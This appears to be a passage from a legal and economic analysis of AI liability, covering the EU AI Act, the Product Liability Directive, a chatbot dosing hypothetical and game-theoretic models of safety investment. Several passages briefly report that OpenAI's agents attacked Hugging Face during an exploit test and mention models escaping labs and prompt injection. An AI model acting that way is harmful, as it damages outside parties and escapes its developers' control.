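The comparison works well for a test like ExploitGym because few companies run such tests, the danger is plain, and the people at risk have no say. But the rule traditionally covers injuries and physical damage, not stolen code. It is also unclear whether the danger would remain if developers took reasonable care. California argues that OpenAI did not take such care, which suggests that ordinary negligence law might be enough.

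### Objections to making developers pay

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists three objections to strict liability for AI companies. It might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might lead AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. Eric Goldman has the same worry as the third objection about the *Garcia* ruling. The second and third objections are serious for models already in use, but they have little force against a rule limited to testing, when the model is still on the developer's own machines and has no customers.

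Liability could also discourage honesty. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour, because the companies that warn most openly about AI's dangers create the best evidence that they foresaw the harm. This drawback is greater under negligence than under strict liability, where what a company knew would matter mainly for punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

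In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, with evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Rules on how to contain models during tests could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A check before release would not have, because the attack happened during that kind of evaluation.

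Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflict over who pays. Some supporters of liability treat it as a reason not to regulate. Marcus (2026) rejects that conclusion in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, though he supports making AI companies pay for the damage they cause. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. The loss was probably small for a company of OpenAI's size, so paying for it would give OpenAI only a modest reason to spend more on containment. A much larger accident could cost more than any one developer can pay.

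Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual insurer that the leading developers would fund. It would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Because each member could lose money from the others' accidents, each would have a reason to ask how its rivals contain their models. But if five developers each put in $200 million, a single $1 billion accident would empty the fund. The members also compete fiercely and may not want to show one another how they test their next models.

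## The European Union's rules for the whole chain

The European Union has two laws that expressly cover AI, whereas California is suing OpenAI under laws that weren't written with AI in mind. Together, the two EU laws apply to most firms in the stack. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what firms must do to prevent harm, and public authorities enforce it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, determines who compensates an injured person. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

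The two laws are meant to work together. A firm that the Act treats as the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer under the directive. If the firm breaks the Act's safety rules, an injured person can more easily win a claim against it. The Act applies directly throughout the EU, while the directive takes effect through laws that each member state must pass.

### Roles under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role, and one firm can have several roles. Article 3 defines a provider as a firm that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its work. The developer of the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot is a model provider, and the application builder is a system provider if it sells the chatbot as its own product.

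If the pharmacy ordered the chatbot from the builder and offers it to customers under the pharmacy's name, it fits the definition of a provider, even though it looks like a deployer. It has had a system developed and put it into use as its own. The pharmacy's duties could therefore depend on whose name appears in the chat window.

The fine-tuner is not a model provider, because its training used far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Act defines no separate role for chip makers, cloud companies or inference engine developers, and applies to them mainly as suppliers to high-risk systems.

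### What a model developer must tell the builder

Article 53 requires a model provider to give information to firms that want to build the model into their own systems. The information must let them understand what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the developer's rules on acceptable use, and the licence
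- the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the form and maximum length of its inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected them

This should give the builder a better view of its supplier, a view that Cobbe and colleagues found very limited. However, the list doesn't mention test results. The developer has to record its evaluations in separate documentation, which regulators can request, but a builder could receive everything in Annex XII without learning how often the model gets a dose wrong. The builder could argue that understanding the model's limits includes knowing its error rate, and that seems right, but it would have to know enough to ask for the rate.

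Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require providers of ordinary systems to give deployers technical information. Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but only providers of high-risk systems must also give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known dangers.

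### High-risk systems and changes of role

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. A chatbot that only looks up drug leaflets is probably not high-risk, but one marketed for working out a patient's dose might well be, because it could count as a medical device.

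The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, watch how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

Under Article 25, a deployer or any other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

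- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that starts using a general writing assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. That is fair, since the assistant's maker didn't choose this use. But the employer then needs technical information that only the maker has. Article 25 requires the maker to cooperate and supply it, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious maker can avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms, which would leave the employer with all of a provider's obligations but little of the knowledge needed to meet them.

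The provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies it with tools, services or components must also agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. If the pharmacy's chatbot were high-risk, this would cover the model host and the fine-tuner. It would not cover people who publish free, open-source tools such as vLLM, though it would cover those who publish general-purpose models. The rule should help small builders because a supplier can't refuse to discuss these terms, but it doesn't require the supplier to share any of the loss if something goes wrong.

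### What applies now

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the omnibus, which delayed a core part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The delay affects the high-risk rules, including Article 25.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | Everyone in the chain | Since February 2025 |
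| Document the model and inform builders | Model providers | Since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Providers of the most advanced models | Since August 2025 |
| Tell people they are talking to a machine | System providers | Since August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Providers, deployers and suppliers | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
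| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers, deployers and suppliers | Delayed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

Providers of systems that were already generating text or images also got extra time to mark their output as machine-made.

The duties in force fall mostly on model developers. The duties that would connect the builder, its suppliers and the deployer will not take effect for at least a year. Until then, written agreements between these firms depend on their bargaining power.

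### Software as a product

The 1985 directive that the new one replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive says that it is, and recital 13 (part of the introductory text that guides courts) adds that this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. An EU court would therefore not need to decide whether an app is a product or a service, the question argued in *Garcia*.

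A narrower version of that argument could still hold, because recital 13 excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

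A chatbot's maker seems unlikely to succeed with the defence that a wrong dose is also only information. The recital's examples are fixed content, such as e-books, whereas a chatbot generates its answer by running. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". The defence would be stronger for the publisher of an inaccurate leaflet in the chatbot's database.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, who those users are, and whether the product can learn after it is sold. Liability is strict. Under recital 31, listing a defective product's dangers does not make it safe, so a dangerous chatbot would still be defective even if it came with a warning that "AI can make mistakes."

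### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under Article 4, a firm is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has one designed, or puts its name on one. A pharmacy that offers the chatbot under its own brand is therefore probably a manufacturer, like the builder. If the chat window carried only the builder's name, the pharmacy would more likely be a distributor. A distributor is liable only if no responsible firm in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name such a firm or its own supplier within a month of the injured person's request.

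Article 8 also makes the maker of a defective component liable if the product's manufacturer allowed the component into the product and it made the product defective. A component can be intangible, so a model or a fine-tuned version of it should qualify. A digital service that the product needs to do its job should qualify too, so a model host could be liable if its settings damage the answers. It is much less clear whether a chip in a distant data centre is a component of a chatbot.

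If the manufacturer of a product or component is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign model developers to appoint an authorised representative. The directive's definition seems wide enough to include representatives appointed under the Act, so a firm that agreed to handle paperwork for an American developer could have to pay for injuries.

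Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes a manufacturer as well. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so a small fine-tune could qualify even if it is far below the Commission's one-third threshold.

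### Control through updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The ability to send updates counts as control. The builder of an online chatbot can change it at any time, so the builder can rarely use this defence.

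Control also includes authorising someone else's modification. A developer that runs a paid tuning service makes the modification itself and would have trouble claiming that the result was outside its control. The answer is less clear when someone else downloads the weights and modifies them. A licence that expressly permits fine-tuning could count as authorisation, which would make developers responsible for versions they have never seen. Recital 18 suggests otherwise, since merely making it possible to combine products, or not forbidding it, doesn't amount to consent. But that passage is about adding components, and expressly permitting modification goes further than not forbidding it. Courts will have to decide whether such a licence counts as authorisation.

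### The open-source exemption

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who contributes to an inference engine is not liable under it. A builder that puts the engine into its product is liable for the engine's defects and has no claim against the volunteer under the directive. The patient can still claim against the builder, and the builder has a reason to check the software it downloads.

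The exemption is harder to apply to a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian software maker, doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, though he isn't sure. His doubt is probably justified for a model whose developer earns money from the same release. Kimi K3's licence would be particularly hard to describe as open source because it requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

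### Proving the claim

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A patient facing four companies and a model with billions of parameters might be unable to do this without help, and the directive offers two kinds.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The request must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence clearly, which would prevent a developer from handing over only a mass of raw logs. The duty covers evidence the defendant has, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the pharmacy may get little more than a chat transcript, which is a good reason to sue the builder and its suppliers as well.

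Article 10 then lets a court presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove. It must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court presumes that it caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. If the patient's expert puts the original question to a saved copy of the chatbot 100 times and gets a dangerous dose 30 times, that should be more than enough to show that a defect is likely, whatever the cause inside the model.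 The defendants can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

*The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) notes that a product is presumed defective if it breaks the AI Act's mandatory safety requirements. This is the most important connection between the two laws, and the omnibus has weakened it for now by delaying some of those requirements. A patient hurt by a high-risk medical chatbot in 2027 can't establish the presumption by showing that its provider failed to keep proper logs or test its accuracy, because the Act will not yet require either.

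### One wrong dose, three possible faults

Suppose a German customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol he can take for back pain. The usual maximum for an adult is 4 grams a day, but the chatbot's answer is 8. He follows the advice for several days and damages his liver, which costs him €100,000 in lost earnings and medical bills.

The pharmacy ordered the chatbot and put its own name on it. The builder assembled it, and an eight-person firm fine-tuned the model on its own machines. An American developer had licensed out the model's weights for a fee. All of them put their products on the market after 8 December 2026.

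The pharmacy and the builder are liable wherever the defect arose, because each is a manufacturer of the finished chatbot and Article 8 makes manufacturers liable for defective components. Under Article 12 they are jointly and severally liable with any other liable firm, so the patient can collect the full €100,000 from any of them that can pay.

Suppose first that the model was wrong from the start, and an unmodified copy also recommends 8 grams. The patient can add the developer to the claim. The developer's best reply is that nobody is entitled to expect correct doses from a general model, especially if its documentation warned against medical use. This could succeed if the error was rare, but it would be much weaker if the developer had promoted the model for healthcare. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but that defence is judged against the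 most advanced knowledge available, and anyone could have asked the model about paracetamol.

The fine-tuner is also at risk. If its work counts as a substantial modification, Article 11 excuses it only if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so there may be no such part. The exemption fits a refurbished car better, because a new engine doesn't affect the brakes. The copy that Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping would be the fine-tuner's best evidence.

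Suppose the untouched copy gives the right dose, and the error came from the fine-tuner's transcripts, which mixed up daily and two-day totals. The fine-tuner is liable as the maker of a defective component. The developer should escape liability, because the defect arose later and outside its control, unless a court treats its licence as authorising the change. If the fine-tuner had used the developer's paid tuning service, the developer could well be liable too.

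Finally, suppose the model and the fine-tuning were sound, but the builder's code looked up the wrong tablet strength. The customer had 1-gram tablets but received the advice for 500-milligram ones, that eight a day were safe. Neither the developer nor the fine-tuner supplied a defective component, so the customer can claim only from the pharmacy and the builder.

| Where the fault lies | Who is liable to the patient | Who should bear the loss in the end |
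|---|---|---|
| Original model | Pharmacy, builder, model developer, and possibly the fine-tuner | Model developer |
| Fine-tuning | Pharmacy, builder, fine-tuner, and possibly the developer if it ran the tuning | Fine-tuner |
| Application | Pharmacy and builder | Builder |

The last column depends on claims between the firms. Article 14 lets a firm that has paid the patient seek the money under national law from others that are liable. If the pharmacy pays, it can claim against the builder, and either can claim against the supplier at fault.

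As an exception, a manufacturer can waive by contract its right to recover money from the maker of a software component, if that maker was a small enterprise when it marketed the component. A small enterprise generally has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting linked companies. If the builder signed such a waiver, it could not recover the €100,000 from the eight-person fine-tuner, so the only firm that saw the transcripts would have no money at stake. The EU allows these waivers to protect innovation by small firms, and the patient gets paid either way.

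Article 15 stops a contract from limiting what the patient can claim, but it does not cover what the firms agree among themselves. The liability caps common in software contracts could still leave the pharmacy with most of the loss. The directive expressly allows waivers only for small suppliers, so a pharmacy might argue that a large developer's cap is unenforceable, but national law would decide that.

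The patient's own mistakes can reduce the award, but an outsider's actions cannot. If an attacker had used a prompt injection to change the dose, the builder would still owe the full amount, provided the chatbot's weakness to such attacks made it defective.

### Losses the directive does not cover

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If EU law had applied to the cases above, the directive would not have covered most of the losses.

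| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Moffatt's overpaid air fare | No | Purely financial |
| Derek Mobley's rejected job applications | No | Discrimination |
| The Capital One customers' stolen data | No | A leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data |
| The German publisher's reputation | No | Companies can't claim |
| Hugging Face's clean-up costs | No | Companies can't claim |
| Sewell Setzer's death | Yes, if a defect caused it | Death and personal injury |

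These people and companies could still use other laws, such as contract, data protection or negligence law, but they would lose the directive's help with proof.

Which rules apply also depends on when the product went on the market. A chatbot that went on the market in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it hurts someone in 2028. But if its builder substantially modifies it, the law treats it as a new product from that moment. Replacing the chatbot's model could count as a substantial modification, so many older AI products may come under the directive within a few years.

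### Which states are ready

The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026. No state had missed it as of 6 December, but several almost certainly will. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

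Germany's parliament has since passed the law, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. He reports that in Austria, consultation on the justice ministry's draft closed on 12 November and parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December.

This could matter a great deal to a patient in a state that is late in adopting the directive. A person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute, so the patient might have to argue again about whether software is a product. The patient could in principle sue the government for its delay, but that would be a slow way to get compensation.

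National laws will also differ somewhat, even though the directive mostly forbids it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will bar manufacturers from using the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, an exclusion the directive permits. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect or causal link. That would help people harmed by AI, but the directive doesn't expressly allow it, and a company could challenge it.

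### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to cover claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have made it easier to sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to show fault. Companies could also have sued, and national law would have decided which losses counted.

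The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing a lack of agreement, according to Baker McKenzie. The European Parliament's record of the file, *AI liability directive*, dates the official withdrawal to October 2025. Negligence claims over AI now depend on national law.

Parliament was already divided. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion for its internal market committee, called the law "premature and unnecessary" because the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive were so new, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and warned that 27 different national systems would suffocate European start-ups, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.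 A study that Parliament published that July found both liability laws inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended strict liability rules designed for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

### The October 2026 dispute

The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. At a debate in Parliament on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," as Stanciuc reports. She wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development.

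Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She said the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari and has criticised the Commission for enforcing the Act too weakly.

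Van Sparrentak's comparison helps her case less than it seems to, because the Product Liability Directive will already make a manufacturer pay if its AI product injures someone at home. Her point about testing is much stronger. An experimental model that escapes from a laboratory hasn't been put on the market, and its first victims are likely to be companies, which can't claim under the directive.

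Kokalari's reply doesn't deal with that gap, since the AI Act compensates nobody and may not apply to testing. Złotowski's argument about timing is better. No court has yet issued a judgment under the Product Liability Directive, and legislators would know more about what to add after a few years of cases. Waiting makes sense for injuries, where the new rules may be enough, but it makes less sense for companies harmed during testing and for purely financial losses, because no judgment can extend the directive to them.

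Reviving the old proposal would help those claimants only partly. Hugging Face could already point to considerable evidence of carelessness in OpenAI's own report, so easier proof would have made less difference than in most cases. A rejected job applicant would gain more if the employer or the vendor had to disclose how its system ranked people. Both would still have to show that someone was careless, which van Sparrentak's comparison implies they should not have to do. Removing that requirement would take a new strict liability law, and its supporters would have to persuade a Commission that withdrew a milder proposal a year ago.

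## Why firms in a chain may spend too little on safety

A strict liability law for AI would still have to settle which firm in the chain pays. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. The aim is to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, which means allowing some accidents, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

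In negligence cases, courts may have to compare those costs themselves. Under the Hand test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff compare this with their own strict liability test, under which the court decides only which party was best placed to weigh the costs and act on the result, and makes that party pay. Their test suits AI well, because a judge is unlikely to know what it costs to retrain a model.

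### One fault in a hundred applications

Suppose 100 application builders rent the same model, and a fault in it gives each an expected loss of $10,000, or $1 million in total. The developer can remove the fault for $200,000. Alternatively, each builder can spend $6,000 to protect its own product, which prevents 80% of its loss.

If the developer bears the losses, it will spend $200,000 to avoid paying $1 million, and there are no other costs. If the developer bears none of the losses and the builders act alone, each builder spends $6,000 and still expects to lose $2,000. Each builder's decision is sensible, but together the builders bear $800,000 in costs, four times what the developer would have spent.

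The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here only because so many builders use its model. With 20 builders, protecting each product separately would cost $160,000, including the remaining losses, and would be cheaper than the developer's repair. With 25, the two options would cost the same. The dispute over the Model Context Protocol was partly about this kind of comparison, between changing a few software kits and changing thousands of applications.

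### Why the firms might not strike a bargain

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is cheap enough, the parties will reach the least costly outcome no matter who the law initially makes bear the loss. In the example, the repair is worth $8,000 to each builder. If each pays the developer $2,000, the developer covers its costs and each builder is $6,000 better off. The law then affects who pays for the repair, but not whether it happens.

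This works only if builders can tell whether the developer has removed the fault. Suppose a builder pays the $2,000, drops its own protection, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer will keep its promise. It expects to lose 60% of $10,000, or $6,000, so its total expected cost is $8,000, the same as if it had protected itself. If it thinks the chance is lower than 40%, it won't pay. If nobody can check the developer's work, the developer also has a reason to take the money and do nothing.

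Builders may also wait for one another to pay for the repair. Forty of them could fund it at $5,000 each and still gain more than they spent, but the other 60 would get the repaired model for free, and every builder would prefer to be among the 60. A developer that sells access can solve this by adding $2,000 to every customer's bill, but this doesn't work for a developer that gives its weights away.

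The bargain also fails if the builders' customers bear most of the harm. Suppose each builder bears only a tenth of the $10,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. Protecting itself would then cost a builder $6,000 and save it only $800, so it does nothing. The repair would be worth $1,000 to each builder and $100,000 to all of them together, which is half its cost, so they wouldn't pay for it either.

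| Who bears the loss | What the firms do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer removes the fault | $200,000 |
| Builders, acting alone | Each protects its own product | $800,000 |
| Builders, after a bargain | They pay the developer to remove the fault | $200,000 |
| Mostly customers | Nothing | $1,000,000 |

The customers could in theory pay for the repair themselves, but they probably don't know about the fault. People who never used the product are in an even worse position, because they have no dealings with any of the firms. LawAI (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, therefore asked for clear liability rules "especially for harms to non-users". Hugging Face was one such non-user when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

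### Firms that cannot pay

Liability may also fail to deter a firm because nobody can make it pay more than it owns, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in the 1980s. Suppose the fault has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage, which is again an expected loss of $1 million. A developer with $1.5 million in assets can lose only that amount, so its own expected loss is at most $150,000, and skipping the $200,000 repair saves it money. It would need at least $2 million in assets for the repair to be worth paying for. A liability cap in a contract has a similar effect on a rich firm, but only for claims by the other party to the contract.

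Compulsory insurance is one remedy. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it to car insurance, which ensures that victims receive some money even if the driver has none. Premiums that depend on safety standards could also restore the developer's incentive to fix the fault. But the insurer would have to tell careful developers from careless ones, and it may be no better at this than the builders. If it charges both the same premium, victims still get paid, but the premium gives the developer no reason to fix the fault.

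Another remedy is to make a richer firm pay. Under the proposed AI LEAD Act in the United States, a deployer may be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could try to recover the money from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent firm is worth little. The rule would give a pharmacy good reason to check its suppliers' finances, but it would push customers towards the largest developers. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

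### Splitting the revenue before doing the work

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to study how a developer and one or more firms that adapt its model would divide the work. The adapting firms, called "domain specialists", could be fine-tuners or application builders. The developer and the specialists first bargain over how to split the future revenue. The developer then invests in the model's performance, and each specialist decides whether to improve it further. Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its own spending.

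In one illustration, the developer gets 80% of the revenue and the specialist 20%. The developer brings the model's performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If a model at that level earns 25 in revenue, the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

Laufer and colleagues find that, for many kinds of costs and revenue, a range of revenue splits would lead both firms to contribute, even if one has much higher costs than the other. The specialist has bargaining power because it can refuse the deal. Depending on its costs and revenue, it will improve the model, sell it unchanged or stay out of the market.

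The result depends on the firms fixing their shares of the revenue before they invest. Each firm then pays the full cost of its own work but keeps only part of the revenue from it, so both tend to invest too little. The paper is about performance, and its reasoning extends to safety only as far as customers will pay more for a safer product.

### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) add safety and a regulator in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product or both. The firms then bargain over shares, and the developer invests. Finally, the specialist either invests or drops out. If it drops out, neither firm earns anything.

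In the simplest version, safety is all that matters to revenue. If the developer adds *x* units of safety and the specialist adds *y*, and the developer's share of the revenue is δ, the payoffs are

developer: δr(x + y) − c₀x²

specialist: (1 − δ)r(x + y) − c₁y²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the firms' costs. Squaring makes each further improvement more expensive than the last. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally. The table shows what happens without a rule, with a minimum of 0.49 for the finished product only, and with minimums of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product.

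| | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Rule for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Rules for both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to safety and stops there, because the next improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Under the second rule, the developer can add nothing because it knows the law requires the specialist to bring safety up to 0.49. The specialist still earns just enough to stay in business. Final safety falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, and almost all the profit goes to the developer. With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a minimum just above 0.375 would cut safety by nearly a quarter.

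Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, for any split that gives each firm a share, some weak rule backfires. They also simulated a developer with three specialists, with revenue depending on both performance and safety. In that simulation, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. A promise alone couldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 (0.313) than by keeping its promise (0.25). The rule makes the promise credible, so both firms should want the rule.

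The backfiring depends on the developer moving first, with its share of the revenue already fixed. The developer then saves money by doing less, and the specialist can't respond by paying it less. The specialist also has no other developer to turn to. If the specialist could easily switch to a rival's model, a developer that stopped investing in safety might lose the customer.

### One developer and several competing firms

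*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models a developer that sells at least two competing firms access to its AI. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

First, the developer chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms next choose their own safety spending, and finally how much to produce. The developer's profit is its fees minus the costs of running the model and making it safer. A firm's profit is its sales minus its production costs, access fee, safety spending and losses from accidents. The developer does not pay for accidents directly.

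Accidents become rarer as the model trains on more safety data. If the developer collects *n* examples and a firm collects *k* of its own, the firm's effective amount of data is

k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples are less relevant to the firm's work. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth only 100 of the firm's, but they help every firm at once.

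Firms do less safety work when the developer does more, but never by enough to reduce the total. The developer has a reason to invest because firms will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer accidents, but it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, also do some safety training themselves, and have as much bargaining power as the developer. If ρ is 0.5, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. Charging by the token reduces its investment further.

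The competing firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because some of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. This doesn't show that they spend too much for the public's good, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

A minimum safety standard never reduces total safety spending in this model, whether it applies to the developer or to the firms. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy says the 2025 result differs because that paper simplified costs and left out competition and the details of bargaining. Timing probably matters too, because the developer here negotiates its fee after investing, so it can't cut safety without weakening its case for a high fee.

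Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on how the firms write their contracts. Neither model fits the pharmacy's application builder well, since a small builder usually pays a published price without negotiating. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

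### The case for going to court

Making the developer liable would address its lack of incentive more directly. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that this leads to results similar to the original's. Coase would have predicted roughly this, because the fees adjust. Similar results are much less likely when the injured people are outsiders or the firms can't bargain.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that courts should look for the cheapest cost avoider rather than debate whether software is a product or a service. The Florida court that allowed the claim against Lyft over its app came close to this approach, relying partly on Lyft being in the best position to control the risk. Sharkey argues that model developers, as component makers, may also be best placed to make the finished product safe.

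Lawsuits can also reveal dangers that regulators miss. Sharkey compares AI to medicines, whose rarer side effects may appear only once a large and varied population takes them. The US Supreme Court has noted that the drug regulator has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits by injured patients uncover hazards and encourage manufacturers to disclose them. Lawsuits reveal less if the parties settle before the evidence comes out, as they did in *Garcia*.

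Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that courts can often assess liability without seeing inside an AI system, because many legal tests concern the firm's conduct or the product's design rather than the model's reasoning. A court could decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested its model on dangerous drug pairs, or whether a safer design was available, without knowing why the model recommended ibuprofen.

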